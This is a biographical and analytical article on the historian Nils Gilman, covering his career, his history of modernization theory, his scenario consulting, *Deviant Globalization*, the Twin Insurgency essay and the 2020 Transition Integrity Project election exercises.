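# Nils Gilman: his career as historian, futures consultant, university administrator and think-tank executive

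## Who Nils Gilman is, and the order of his career

Nils Gilman is an American historian who writes about the future of government. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and then made his career outside academic departments. He worked at software companies, in scenario consulting and in the office of Berkeley's chancellor before joining the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, in 2017. As of 2026, he is a senior advisor to the Institute and deputy editor of its magazine, *Noema*. His best-known books are *Mandarins of the Future*, a history of American social scientists' theory that poor countries would develop along the West's path, and *Children of a Modest Star*, written with Jonathan Blake, on how to govern problems that cross borders, such as climate change and pandemics.

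According to the World Health Summit's *Nils Gilman*, a speaker biography, he is also research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel and a cofounder of the Impact Council at a Berlin centre for traditional and integrative medicine attached to the Charité, the city's university hospital. The biography does not explain what the Futurific Institute does. It does describe his work with Georg Seifert of the Charité on what the two call "planetary salutogenesis". Salutogenesis is the study of what keeps people healthy. Gilman and Seifert take the idea from Dutch and Nordic health research and apply it to the whole biosphere, asking how governments and institutions would look if their designers started from the conditions that produce health. Gilman also writes a newsletter, *Small Precautions*, and hosts a podcast, *Futurology*. The Democracy & Culture Foundation's *Nils Gilman* adds that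 he is executive editor of Berggruen Press, the Berggruen Institute's book imprint.

Gilman set out the order of his career in Roueché's *Nils Gilman*, an interview for the magazine *TANK* after the 2024 US election. He said he spent six and a half years in software, seven in consulting and four as chief of staff at Berkeley, then moved to Berggruen in the spring of 2017. He also said he had taught occasionally but had never had an academic appointment. Most of the calendar dates come from a short career history that the Berggruen Institute published when it announced his appointment. The year of his doctorate, 2000, comes from *Mandarins of the Future*, a book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

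| Years | Post or event |
|---|---|
| To 2000 | BA, MA and PhD in history, UC Berkeley (doctorate 2000) |
| About 2000 to 2006 | Software companies: Plumtree, BEA Systems, Salesforce |
| 2003 | *Mandarins of the Future*; *Staging Growth* (co-editor) |
| 2006 to about 2013 | Consultant and research director, Global Business Network and Monitor Group |
| 2011 | *Deviant Globalization* (co-editor) |
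| About 2013 to 2014 | Founding executive director, Social Science Matrix, UC Berkeley |
| 2014 to 2017 | Associate chancellor and chief of staff to the chancellor, UC Berkeley |
| 2017 | Vice president for programs, Berggruen Institute |
| 2019 | Cofounder of the Transition Integrity Project, which ran scenario exercises on a disputed US presidential election |
| By early 2024 | Chief operating officer and executive vice president, Berggruen Institute |
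| 2024 | *Children of a Modest Star* (with Jonathan Blake) |
| 2026 | Senior advisor, Berggruen Institute |

### The software years

The Org's *Nils Gilman*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists Plumtree Software, BEA Systems and Salesforce as Gilman's employers. Most other biographies mention only Salesforce, or Salesforce and BEA. All three firms sold enterprise software, which companies use to run their operations.

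Plumtree made corporate portals, which are single web pages through which employees can reach information held in many separate company systems. Boulton (2005), in *Bells Tolling for Standalone Portal Plays?*, ranked Plumtree among the most successful portal makers since 1996, but reported that the market had been turning against firms that sold portals and little else. In August 2005 BEA bid $200 million for Plumtree.

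BEA's WebLogic line was built around an application server, the software that sits between a company's databases and the programs people use, and keeps those programs running. BEA presented WebLogic in its product documentation as one package of server, development tools, integration software and a portal, so in buying Plumtree it was buying a competitor to its own portal.

Marc Benioff founded Salesforce in 1999 to offer software on demand. Customers use the program over the internet and share one system, whereas previously each company had installed and maintained its own copy. Benioff called this "The End of Software" (Hempel, 2009, *Salesforce Hits Its Stride*). Gilman therefore worked both for makers of traditional enterprise software and for the company that had set out to replace it.

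His own work at these firms seems to have been in marketing. The Org describes the start of his career as marketing and management consulting. The only exact title, director of developer marketing at Salesforce, comes from me.sh's *Nils Gilman*, an unsigned profile that is full of praise and cites no sources. It also gives him a marketing role at BEA. Other biographies are vaguer and make him sound more senior. The Hoover Institution's *Oral history interview with Nils Gilman* (2025) mentions "leadership roles" at software companies, and Meeting of the Minds' *About Nils Gilman*, from his time in the chancellor's office, calls him an executive. A marketing director could fit either description, so the accounts are compatible, but the exact title depends on a weak source.

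Developer marketing is aimed at programmers, who may never buy software themselves but whose habits decide which platform their company builds on. In techpartner.news' *BEA beefs up developer, SOE initiatives*, for example, BEA's new vice president of developer marketing, Cornelius Willis, described plans to make it easier for programmers to build on the firm's technology. One was a new version of WebLogic that let them deploy applications on a limited scale at a low price. Presumably some of them would later want the full version. It is unknown whether Gilman had any part in that campaign.

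The biographies do not date the three jobs, and their order is uncertain. The Org lists Salesforce first and Plumtree last, which would fit a CV that starts with the most recent post. If Salesforce did come last, and Gilman joined BEA through its takeover of Plumtree, he would have had to fit both BEA and Salesforce into the months between late 2005 and the start of his consulting career in 2006. He spent one sentence on the whole period when he spoke to Roueché. The episode notes to Per Capita's *In Conversation with Nils Gilman* mention Silicon Valley as a stage in his intellectual journey, between Berkeley after the Cold War and scenario planning, but give no details.

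He kept up his work in history during this time. His first two books came out in 2003, about three years after his doctorate and midway through his years in software.

### Dates and titles in dispute

The Berggruen Institute's announcement says Gilman worked as a consultant from 2006 to 2014, but he probably left full-time consulting in 2013. He puts his time in consulting at seven years, not eight, and his time in software at six and a half. Meeting of the Minds gives a similar total of thirteen years for the two. Before he became associate chancellor in 2014, he was also the founding executive director of Social Science Matrix, a Berkeley institute for research across the social sciences. He must have left consulting, or at least full-time consulting, by the time he took that job. The Institute's date could still be right if he kept some clients into 2014.

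The two accounts also differ on how long he worked for the chancellor. According to the announcement, he served Nicholas Dirks, then chancellor, for three years. Gilman remembers four years as chief of staff and doesn't mention Matrix. From 2013 to the spring of 2017 is about four years, so he has probably counted the Matrix post as part of the one that followed it. On that reading, his periods of six and a half, seven and four years, counted from his doctorate in 2000, run to 2017 without a gap. Three years is still the better figure for his time in the chancellor's office alone.

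His titles at Berggruen changed several times, and many biographies give outdated ones. He arrived in 2017 as the Institute's first vice president for programs and was still vice president in March 2022, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Residency*. He was promoted to chief operating officer within the next two years. His Berggruen staff page, *Nils Gilman*, gives his titles as chief operating officer and executive vice president, and lists *Children of a Modest Star*, published in April 2024, as forthcoming. He held the same post in May 2025, when the Hoover Institution recorded its interview with him.

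Since then he has become a senior advisor. The World Health Summit, the Democracy & Culture Foundation and Per Capita all use the newer title, but the Institute's staff page still had his old title, chief operating officer, in March 2026, and The Org still has it. The Long Now Foundation's *Nils Gilman* calls him a senior advisor but says he "directs the day-to-day activities of the Institute", a phrase from his biography as chief operating officer. *TANK* introduced him as the Institute's director, which matches none of his documented titles.

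### Books, journal, fellowships and awards

*Mandarins of the Future* grew out of his dissertation. Roueché dates it 2003, the year on the first edition. American Purpose, the Hoover Institution and the Berggruen staff page all give 2004, perhaps because the book didn't reach most readers until then. The 2007 date in Strategic Studies Quarterly is for a later edition.

Gilman and two colleagues edited *Deviant Globalization*, a collection of pieces by various writers on illicit cross-border trade. American Purpose, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Hoover Institution call him its author, but the Berggruen announcement correctly calls him an editor. He was likewise one of several editors, rather than the author, of *Staging Growth*, a volume on modernization and development in the Cold War.

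Gilman co-wrote *Children of a Modest Star* (Stanford University Press, 2024). He also edited *The Planetary* (Berggruen Press), a collection on the philosophical and political problems raised by humanity's dependence on the Earth's biological and chemical systems. *Mandarins of the Future* is the only book published so far that he wrote alone.

Gilman has been a co-editor of *Humanity*, a scholarly journal on human rights, humanitarianism and development. According to the Berggruen announcement, he had held that role for ten years by 2017. The journal's first issue dates from 2010, so the count may include time spent setting up the journal.

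Two of his fellowships were for his work on planetary government. In March 2022 he and Blake had a residency at Bellagio, the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Italy, to work on the book that became *Children of a Modest Star*. In January and February 2026 he was a fellow of the Institut für die Wissenschaften vom Menschen (IWM), an institute for advanced study in Vienna. His project there was titled "The Architecture of Planetary Realism" (IWM 2026). It builds on the 2024 book and its principle of "planetary subsidiarity", under which each problem goes to the smallest body able to handle it and only problems beyond any state's reach go to planetary institutions. The project adds the language of security, treating the biosphere as something to defend on the same footing as territory. He has also been a fellow of the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy think tank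 in Washington.

American Purpose lists two prizes for his journalism, a Sidney Award from the *New York Times* for long-form writing and an Albie Award from the *Washington Post* for work on international political economy. Columnists David Brooks at the *Times* and Daniel Drezner at the *Post* chose the winners as their picks of the year's best writing, so the awards are somewhat less formal than the newspapers' names suggest. The Rockefeller Foundation's biography also lists both awards, but neither biography names the winning articles or gives a year.

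Less is certain about his next book, which the World Health Summit calls *Three Visions, One Planet* and lists under Tre Oci Press. Tre Oci is a Berggruen venture. The Berggruen Institute's *Tre Oci Book Club* describes a series of books rooted in lectures and meetings at the Casa dei Tre Oci, the Institute's house in Venice, with authors such as Slavoj Žižek and Peter Sloterdijk. In late November 2026 the series list included nothing by Gilman.

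A second title, *The Coming World Order*, has also circulated under his name with the date 2026. It would fit the lecture he gave in Vienna that February. The lecture announcement, IWM's *What Is a ‘World Order’?*, declares the liberal international order dead and argues that any workable successor must put ecological survival first. *The Coming World Order* and *Three Visions, One Planet* could be one book renamed before publication or two separate projects. Nothing published by late November 2026 connects them, and only *Three Visions, One Planet* has a named publisher.

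## Mandarins of the Future: his history of modernization theory

*Mandarins of the Future* is a history of modernization theory. Cullather's *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory* describes the theory as the set of ideas American officials used to work out their obligations to newly independent states. Officials drew on it for foreign aid, trade and counterinsurgency (the fight against guerrilla movements).

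### One path, five stages

In a review of Michael Latham's *Modernization as Ideology*, the historian Michael Hunt identifies four beliefs that modernization theorists shared. They divided societies sharply into traditional and modern, with the United States as the fullest example of a modern one. They thought every country moved from traditional to modern along the same path. They expected economic, social and political changes to depend on one another, so that factories, schools and political parties would each help bring about the others. And they thought contact with modern societies would speed up change in stagnant ones.

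Modernization theorists used the category "traditional" very loosely. Bram De Ridder of KU Leuven points out in his *Two-minute review* of Gilman's book that they lumped together Latin America, Africa and Asia, whatever their histories.

Walt Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the theory its best-known form in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), which divided development into five stages. In a traditional society, limited technology keeps output per person low. In the second stage, the preconditions for take-off, a central state forms, transport improves and some people begin to invest. During the take-off, which lasts two or three decades, growth becomes normal. In the drive to maturity, modern technology spreads from a few leading industries to the whole economy. In the last stage, the age of high mass consumption, ordinary families buy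 cars and household appliances.

Rostow defined take-off partly as a rise in investment from about 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent. He assumed that a poor country needed roughly $3.50 of new capital for each extra dollar of yearly output. If its population grew by 1 percent a year, the country had to invest 3.5 percent of its income just to keep income per person level. To raise income per person by 2 percent a year, it needed total growth of about 3 percent, and so had to invest about 10.5 percent of its income, more than most poor countries could save.

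Rostow therefore argued that most new states would need outside help before they could grow on their own. According to *Mandarins, Guns and Money*, a review in The Nation of several books on Cold War social science, he also warned that if the United States didn't supply it, Communists would exploit the confusion that rapid change brings.

Rostow subtitled his book *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, intending the comparison with Marx. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2016) quotes him recalling that he had promised at eighteen, while at Yale, to write an alternative to Marxism. He kept Marx's idea of history as a fixed series of stages but changed the endpoint from communism to American capitalism. Gilbert Rist, a historian of development, called the result "Marxism without Marx".

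### From Harvard to the White House

Gilman tells the story through three institutions, each closer to government than the one before.

Gilman begins with Harvard's Department of Social Relations, which brought together sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists from 1946. Its leading figure, the sociologist Talcott Parsons, wanted a single theory for all the social sciences. He used "pattern variables", a set of either/or choices that describe how people treat one another in a given role. For example, an employer may choose a worker for his ability or for the family he was born into, and a judge may apply the same rule to everyone or favour his friends. Parsons devised the scheme for social action in general, but it was easy to classify achievement and general rules as modern and birth and personal ties as traditional, which made a previously vague contrast look scientific.

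Political scientists then took up the theory through the Social Science Research Council's Committee on Comparative Politics, which Gabriel Almond chaired. Scholars of comparative government had mostly studied Western constitutions, which were a poor guide to politics in new African and Asian states. Almond proposed comparing functions instead. He argued that every political system must express people's interests, combine them into policies, and make and enforce rules, whether through parties or clans. This let scholars compare countries as different as Britain and Burma. But Almond had taken his list of functions from Western governments, where separate bodies performed each one, so countries that arranged things differently tended to look unfinished.

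Historians disagree about the Committee's politics. Paul Cammack, in *Capitalism and Democracy in the Third World* (1997), claimed that its main aim was to block democratic advances in former colonies. Gilman rejects this, saying that Cammack confuses Almond and his colleague Lucian Pye, who were liberals, with Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who cared much more about order.

MIT's Center for International Studies turned the theory into advice, work that Harvard's social scientists, busy with their general theory, had avoided. The Nation traces the Center to Project Troy, a State Department commission on radio jamming and psychological warfare against the Soviet Union. When the department's money ran out, the economist Max Millikan, who had briefly been an assistant director of the CIA, sought funding from the CIA and the Ford Foundation, which his former boss then ran. In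 1953 the foundation gave the Center $1.8 million. MIT contributed almost nothing.

Rostow, whom Millikan had brought to MIT, wrote speeches for John F. Kennedy and followed him into government, where he took special responsibility for Southeast Asia. In April 1966 he became Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. That year, Rostow's former MIT colleague Ithiel de Sola Pool told a fellow academic that Vietnam was "the greatest social-science laboratory we have ever had".

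Gilman had planned a fourth case study, on the University of Chicago's Committee for the Comparative Study of New Nations, which Edward Shils, Clifford Geertz and others set up in 1959. But the university had not opened the committee's papers, and Shils's own papers are closed until 2045. The omission matters because Shils was among the theory's main authors, and because later historians have found a different idea of modernization at Chicago in the same decade. The anthropologist Robert Redfield ran a project there that treated tradition and modernity as acting on each other and gave more weight to fieldwork and to conversation with scholars abroad. The book's three cases, Harvard, the Committee on Comparative Politics and MIT, therefore make American thinking about modernization look more uniform than it was.

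### The New Deal abroad

Gilman looks to the United States to explain why these scholars found the theory so convincing. Liberals had learned from the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, that experts in a strong state could plan an economy and lift people out of poverty. By the 1950s they were mostly defending its gains and had little prospect of extending them. Gilman writes that the former colonies became a place where "domestically frustrated liberals could act out their social reformist fantasies". American planners even wanted to give southern Vietnam's Mekong Delta its own version of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal agency that had dammed rivers and brought electricity to the rural South.

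He also finds anxiety behind the confidence. Americans offered their country to the world as a model when they were unsure how to define it and faced a Soviet rival with a model of its own. De Ridder's favourite passage in the book describes a contradiction in this effort. Historians of the 1950s held that the United States was unique and that other countries therefore could not copy it, while the social theorists who read them agreed that it was unique but concluded that other countries should copy it. De Ridder thinks Vietnam proved the historians right.

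Gilman also sees common ground between liberal and Communist plans for poor countries. He argues that, from a peasant's perspective, both sides wanted a central state that would collect taxes and keep track of its citizens.

In Gilman's account, the theory's origins also explain its collapse. The theorists had treated 1950s America as the finished form of modern society. By the late 1960s, with the Vietnam War going badly and American cities in turmoil, many American intellectuals no longer saw the country that way, which left the theory without a model for other societies to develop toward. Critics on the left attacked development as domination, and from the right Huntington attacked the division between traditional and modern in a 1971 article, "The Change to Change". Harvard closed the Department of Social Relations in 1972, and the Chicago committee broke up at about the same time.

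Gilman disagrees with Ron Robin about what changed the mood among social scientists. In *The Making of the Cold War Enemy* (2001), Robin blamed Project Camelot, an army-funded study of revolutions that the Pentagon cancelled in 1965 after an outcry in Chile. Gilman thinks the scandal was a symptom of a change already under way. He also sees the theory's fall as part of a wider crisis of the early 1970s, when stagnation and rising raw material prices damaged faith in planned progress in both the Soviet bloc and the West.

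### Latham, Engerman and the reviewers

Other historians had written about the subject before Gilman. *Writing the History of Development*, an essay in the journal *Humanity*, describes a first wave of histories of development in the 1990s. The first group of writers treated development as a way of talking about the world, one that the United States had launched in 1949. Historians of American diplomacy followed them. Gilman accused most of the first group of analysing language and neglecting historical context.

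Gilman was much closer to Latham, whose *Modernization as Ideology* appeared in 2000. Latham studied three Kennedy programmes: the Alliance for Progress, which sent aid to Latin America; the Peace Corps; and the strategic hamlets, fortified villages into which the South Vietnamese government moved peasants to cut them off from guerrillas. Latham saw the theory as an updated and more inclusive version of old American ideas such as Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that the nation was bound to expand across the continent. Gilman puts more weight on what was new. He argues that the national identity behind the theory was itself a product of the years after 1945, and that historians who treat it as timeless miss this.

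In *Modernization from the Other Shore*, published in 2003 like Gilman's book, David Engerman traced the ideas to a third starting point, the years between the world wars, when American experts were trying to understand Russia, their standard example of a backward country. The three accounts are partly compatible. Experts could have learned from Russia in the 1930s and inherited a sense of mission from earlier generations, and still have needed the New Deal and the Cold War to turn these ideas into a doctrine.

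The three men also edited *Staging Growth* (2003) with Mark Haefele. Its essays look beyond the American professors to show that allies and enemies of the United States shared the enthusiasm for rising production and living standards, and some trace the idea of modernization into popular culture. The historian Emily Rosenberg praised the volume for its attention to particular places, since the theorists had claimed that their ideas applied everywhere. *Mandarins of the Future* has much less about the countries that received the theorists' advice.

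Academic journals reviewed *Mandarins* between 2004 and 2007, and much of what they published was favorable. Walter Hixson, in the *American Historical Review*, called the analysis "original, well-researched, probing, and provocative". Johanna Bockman, in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, praised its detail and range, and Daniel Geary, in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, thought it useful for understanding the present as well as the past. The *Review of Politics* titled its review *Science and The American Man* (2005). The publisher chose the comments from Hixson, Bockman and Geary to advertise the book, so they may omit faults those reviewers found.

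William Quandt, a political scientist who reviewed the book for *Ethics and International Affairs*, was better placed to judge it because he had studied at MIT under Pye, Pool and others who appear in it. He remembered struggling as a student to connect Parsons's pattern variables to anything in the real world. "Gilman mostly gets it right," he wrote. He had reservations, but he agreed that his old teachers had been optimistic liberals with America at the centre of their world, and that self-confidence had led them astray in Vietnam. De Ridder complained about the book's style and warned off any reader who could not face the phrase "technocosmopolitan modernization theory".

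### Did the theory change policy?

In his review of Latham, Hunt asked whether American policy would have been much different without modernization theory. This is the most serious difficulty for this kind of history, including Gilman's. Washington might have sent money to Latin America after Castro's revolution in Cuba anyway. The French and the South Vietnamese leader Ngo Dinh Diem had moved peasants into guarded settlements before American professors supplied a rationale. On this view, officials used the theory to justify what they already meant to do.

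Gilman's best evidence against this is the people and money that connected Harvard and MIT to the White House. Joe McCue, a retired Air Force colonel who reviewed the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, thought this was enough to show that an academic theory became the foundation of Johnson's security policy. These connections prove that the theorists had access, but access did not always produce results. In 1954, a week after the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, Rostow and Millikan took part in a conference on a world economic plan and wrote a report for President Eisenhower that urged development aid for the Third World. Eisenhower was too careful with public money to take it up. Rostow and Millikan succeeded with much the same ideas only under a later president who wanted a more active policy.

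Rostow's record in Vietnam is also mixed evidence. He wanted to bomb the enemy's industry and then win over the population with development aid. The plan for aid came from his theory, but his faith in bombing went back to the Second World War, when he had helped choose targets in Germany.

Modernization theorists at first expected economic growth to spread democracy, and De Ridder credits their theory with leading American policymakers to prefer "developmental dictatorships" to fragile democracies. But the Eisenhower administration had turned down Rostow's plan, and according to The Nation, its State Department already saw short-run advantages in military strongmen by the end of the 1950s. The theorists seem to have followed policy on this point.

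The theory probably influenced the content of American programmes more than the decision to intervene. Hunt himself accepts that an American model of development shaped what Kennedy's officials set up. Fear of communism can explain why they spent money in Latin America, but not why they expected the money to carry whole societies through a take-off. Gilman's explanation of the theory's origins also limits what he can claim about its effects, because if professors and officials had both learned their politics from the New Deal, they could have reached similar conclusions separately. Latham's studies of particular programmes come closer to testing the theory's influence than Gilman's history of three academic bodies can.

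### Gilman's later readings

The theory revived as communism fell in Eastern Europe. Pye declared it vindicated in 1990, and Francis Fukuyama gave it a new philosophical form in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). In *Modernization Theory Never Dies*, Gilman (2018) asked why it still influenced policy in the United States and elsewhere fifty years after scholars rejected it. He argued that people like the story Rostow told, an optimistic account of history with a flattering role for policymakers. A later *Foreign Affairs* essay, excerpted on the history website Bunk, likewise finds Rostow's outlook in American aid and democracy programmes, and in American bafflement at Russia's course after the Cold War.

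The 2018 argument partly supports Hunt's doubts, since people who keep a theory because it flatters them are using it as a justification. But the theory has lasted through so many administrations that it must be more than a convenient excuse for Kennedy's or Johnson's advisers.

Gilman's feelings about his subjects had begun to change long before. He told Roueché that he wrote *Mandarins* in his early twenties, and that some readers found it "a pretty acerbic take" on the ambitions of mid-century liberals. By the time he finished, he said, he had more sympathy for them, because he had read further and understood the opposition they faced. He added that twenty-five years of work in large organisations had since taught him how change does and doesn't happen in practice.

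Gilman most recently criticized the modernization theorists in *Thinking Historically about the Future*, a 2026 essay in which he treats them as futurologists and proposes a more modest way to forecast. They identified the large forces that seemed to have made the West modern and projected them onto everyone else. He writes that their "fatal error" was overconfidence that those forces would repeat themselves. They assumed that the same forces were already emerging almost everywhere and that neither political choices nor accidents would divert them, though both had helped to produce the Western outcome. In 2003 he had explained the theory mainly by the hopes and fears of American liberals, whereas his newer criticism would apply to forecasters of any politics who treated one successful case as a general law.

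## Scenario consulting and the book Deviant Globalization

In 2006 Gilman went into scenario planning. Scenario planners distrust single confident forecasts, which Gilman later criticized the modernization theorists for making. They instead work out several plausible futures and ask how a client's plans would fare in each.

### Global Business Network and its method

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, developed scenario planning in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) also credit the French government and the US military with early versions. Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business in the 1970s. According to *Scenario Planning*, an anonymous set of notes from Futures Garden, Peter Schwartz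 led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s and founded Global Business Network (GBN) in 1987 to sell the method to others.

The journalist Kaiser Kuo, who belonged to GBN's network, names Stewart Brand, creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, as one of Schwartz's cofounders (*The Art of the Plausible*, 2024). Large companies hired GBN to run sessions of one or two days. The firm invited outsiders it called "remarkable people", such as the musician Brian Eno, to say things that the client's staff would not think of. The Monitor Group, a larger consultancy, had bought GBN before Gilman arrived.

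In the version Schwartz made popular, a scenario exercise starts with a decision the client has to make. Following steps set by the facilitators, participants list the forces that bear on the decision and separate the fairly predictable ones, such as an ageing population, from the uncertain ones. They pick the two most important uncertainties, combine two possible outcomes of each to get four scenarios, and write a story of how the world reaches each one. Then they test the client's plans against every story and choose early signs that would show which one is coming true.

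Chermack and colleagues summarise a case from NASA. In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center in Houston asked for a twenty-year strategy. The planners chose a team from outside the centre's leadership to write three scenarios. In one the centre mainly managed programmes, in another it excelled at operations, and in the third it became an "integrator" that connected NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the old assumptions. But they kept discussing the integrator idea, which later led to alliances with industry. In 2020 the private company SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. A NASA veteran led the study that describes the case, and nobody can know what the centre would have done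 without the exercise, but it shows how leaders can resist scenarios that challenge their assumptions.

Scenario planners call a belief like the NASA leaders' an "official future". Futures Garden's *Official future* quotes Gilman's definition of the term as a group's "(usually unstated) shared assumptions about what is going to happen in the future". The site's author would reserve the term for futures that organisations announce, such as a carmaker's timetable for self-driving cars. Gilman's wider sense is more useful to a consultant, because people rarely argue about an assumption that nobody has stated.

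### What is known of his consulting

Besides his post at GBN and Monitor, Gilman was a senior practitioner at Monitor 360, a San Francisco group that advised on geostrategic questions, according to an author's note in AbeBooks' listing for *Deviant Globalization*. He told Roueché that he spent his seven consulting years, in the late War on Terror and the early Obama years, working for the "so-called three letter agencies". The phrase usually refers to US intelligence and security services such as the CIA and the NSA.

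He did not name the agencies. Their questions, the scenarios he wrote for them and any use they made of his work are not public either, so it is impossible to judge how good he was at the job that took up most of his thirties. The best public evidence of what he was thinking about is the book he edited during those years with Jesse Goldhammer and Steven Weber, a Berkeley political scientist who also advised Monitor 360.

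### Illicit trade as a form of globalization

The essays in *Deviant Globalization* (2011) cover trades in drugs, people, human organs and malicious software, among others. The editors define deviant globalization as the part of the world economy that meets demand for things that are illegal or repugnant in one place by supplying them from places where morals differ or policing is weaker. Traders profit from the difference in rules. In the editors' account, prohibition creates this opportunity by making a good scarce and expensive without ending demand for it.

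The drug trade through Mexico shows how this works. Cocaine is illegal in the United States, but Americans still buy it at prices that cover the smugglers' risk. Growers in Colombia and smugglers in Mexico can supply it because enforcement there is patchier, and those who can get it across the border earn the most. The trade also moves guns and cash south. By some estimates it employs half a million people in Mexico, more than the country's oil and gas industry. When Colombian and foreign police broke up the Colombian cartels in the 1990s, distribution moved to Mexico. The editors compare such crackdowns to a low dose of antibiotics, which kills the weakest bacteria and leaves the toughest to multiply.

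Smugglers can use the same transport and communications networks as everyone else. A Chinese shipping line can carry illegally felled Burmese hardwood to an Italian furniture maker in an ordinary shipping container. Pakistan's mobile phone networks serve Afghan heroin wholesalers as well as emigrants sending money home. A government that tried to close these channels to criminals would also choke its legal trade, so the editors think a country cannot have legal globalization without the deviant kind. BRINK News' *Technology and the Rise of Deviant Globalization* adds that traders with a secure route for one illicit good often use it for others, then put the profits into legal businesses.

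The editors' most provocative claim is that all this is a form of development. Poor people with no way into the legal economy can earn money in the illicit one, and some save enough to leave. Some Thai women, for instance, have used savings from prostitution to open sewing or hairdressing businesses in their home villages. The editors admit that many workers are coerced and that untaxed profits pay for no schools or roads. They say illicit work is rarely the worst choice a poor person has, but that defence doesn't apply to people who were given no choice.

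The editors think the effects on states are mostly bad. Successful traffickers can bribe officials and use armed men to enforce contracts that no court would uphold. Some also provide security or health care to the people around them. Traffickers don't want to take over the government, since they would then have to serve everyone, including people who bring them no profit. They do best in a weak state that still has working roads and banks, and they try to keep it weak. As residents turn to them for protection, the state loses more authority and may collapse, even though the traffickers depend on it. The editors see something like this in Colombia in the 1980s and in Congo since the 1990s.

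They propose narrowing the differences between countries' rules. They would legalise some trades and regulate others through agreements such as the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, and they think a country acting alone would almost certainly fail.

### Objections to the book

Zabyelina reviewed the book in *Deviant Globalization* (2013), published in *Political Studies Review*. The concept drew sharper criticism outside the universities after the American admiral James Stavridis used it in a newspaper article about terrorism. emptywheel's *Breaking Globalization Is Dangerous* (2013), a post on a political blog, objected that only state power makes these trades illicit, and that corporate globalization had weakened that power.

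The first half of the objection doesn't weaken the argument of Gilman and his co-editors, who say themselves that bans create the market. The second half is stronger. They argue that in Mexico some drug gangs have crippled the government far more than international lenders' austerity programmes ever did. But if those programmes had already cut the state back, the gangs were partly exploiting damage that legal globalization had done. Gilman gave this point much more weight in his next major essay.

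The book has other weaknesses. The editors rank deviant globalization among the most important changes in world power since the Cold War, but estimates of transnational organised crime at the time ran from 1 to 15 percent of world output, which makes it hard to rank against anything. Their remedy also fits some trades better than others. Nearly every country has banned the cocaine trade under United Nations treaties that go back to 1961, so the rules are already close to uniform, and the trade flourishes because enforcement is uneven. The editors do count weak enforcement as part of the problem, but enforcement is much harder to harmonise than law, since a poor country can still lack an honest customs service twenty years after signing a treaty.

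### The Twin Insurgency

Gilman extended the argument to the very rich in *The Twin Insurgency* (2014), published in The American Interest. The idea of a rebellion from above was already in *Plutocratic Insurgency* (2012), a Small Wars Journal paper that continued work begun in 2011 and drew partly on Gilman's work on deviant globalization. Gilman first wrote his essay as the foreword to a book on the subject. His version became the best known, and it won a Sidney Award, according to his biography in Small Wars Journal.

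He begins with the decades after 1945, when governments of almost every kind, capitalist or communist, claimed to serve a growing middle class. That model broke down in the 1970s. International lenders then pressed poor and formerly communist countries to cut spending and open their borders, which left many people without state support and created opportunities for smugglers. In rich countries, a new class made fortunes in finance and technology. These industries sell worldwide and employ relatively few people, so their owners depend less on the prosperity of their fellow citizens than earlier industrialists did.

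According to Gilman, drug gangs and plutocrats both want zones where the state can't limit what they do but still provides the services they use. Neither group wants to govern. Gangs use violence and bribery to create these zones in slums the police avoid, while the rich rely on tax havens, special economic zones and gated communities. People who pay for private schools and guards see less reason to pay taxes for public ones, so public services get worse and more people leave them. Middle-class people lose the most, since they have neither the money to buy their way out nor the ruthlessness for crime.

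The economist Branko Milanovic, in *The two insurgencies* (2016), thought that no single part of Gilman's argument was new and that its strength lay in combining them. The comparison works best for tax havens, where a rich family exploits differences between countries' laws just as a smuggler does. It is weaker for lobbying against taxes at home, which is ordinary politics and doesn't exploit those differences. Gilman conceded that the pattern did not hold everywhere. In China the very rich still depended on the Communist Party, and in Russia Vladimir Putin had brought the first oligarchs under his control.

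In *Revisiting the Plutocratic Insurgency*, written after Donald Trump's return to office in 2025, Gilman judged that he had been roughly right about the technology billionaires. He cited DOGE, the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk led inside the US government. DOGE set out to shrink public institutions, which fits Gilman's account of what plutocrats want. It fits less well with his claim that they don't seek to take over the state, because Musk made the cuts from within it.

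### The 2020 election exercises

Gilman's best-known scenario exercise was the Transition Integrity Project, which he founded in December 2019 with Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor and former Pentagon official, while he worked at the Berggruen Institute. They wanted to know what could go wrong between the November 2020 presidential election and the inauguration in January. Most Americans assumed that the loser would concede and help the winner take over, which scenario planners would call the country's "official future".

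*Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition*, published in August 2020, describes four exercises that the Transition Integrity Project ran that June. More than 100 people took part, 67 of them as players. Seven teams of two or three people played the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, the federal government, the media and the public. The organisers fixed the election result at the start, and the teams could then attempt any action. The other teams argued about whether it would work, umpires weighed the arguments, and a roll of the dice helped settle the outcome. Each team faced opponents who were trying to beat it, unlike participants in a GBN workshop, who write the stories together.

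Much of the play concerned the electors, the people each state appoints to cast its votes for president. Congress counts those votes on January 6.

| Result at the start | Main moves | Position on January 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear, with three states undecided | Someone destroys ballots in Michigan, and its governor sends Congress a rival set of electors | Two men claim the presidency |
| Clear Biden win | Trump's team alleges fraud, then turns to pardons and business deals | Biden takes office |
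| Trump wins the Electoral College 286 to 252 but loses the popular vote | Biden's team withdraws its concession and encourages western states to secede unless Republicans accept electoral reforms | Two men claim the presidency |
| Narrow Biden win | Two state legislatures send rival electors for Trump; four Republican senators accept Biden's victory | Biden takes office and the Secret Service escorts Trump out |

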